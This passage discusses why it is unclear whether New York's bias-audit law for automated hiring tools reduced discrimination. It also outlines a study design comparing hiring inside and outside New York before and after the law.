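No study has shown whether the law reduced discrimination. That would require comparing impact ratios from before and after it took effect, but employers had no duty to publish any before July 2023. Comparing 2023 with 2024 isn't a reliable substitute, because Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 reports to match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Even if a tool's ratio improved, the gain could disappear at the interview stage, which the audit may not cover.

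A better study would compare who the same companies hired for similar jobs inside and outside New York, before and after the law took effect. It would have to include jobs for which the employer stopped using a tool, because the people who replaced it may be more biased or less biased than the tool. New York doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so an applicant who asks for a human review can't tell whether it will be fairer.
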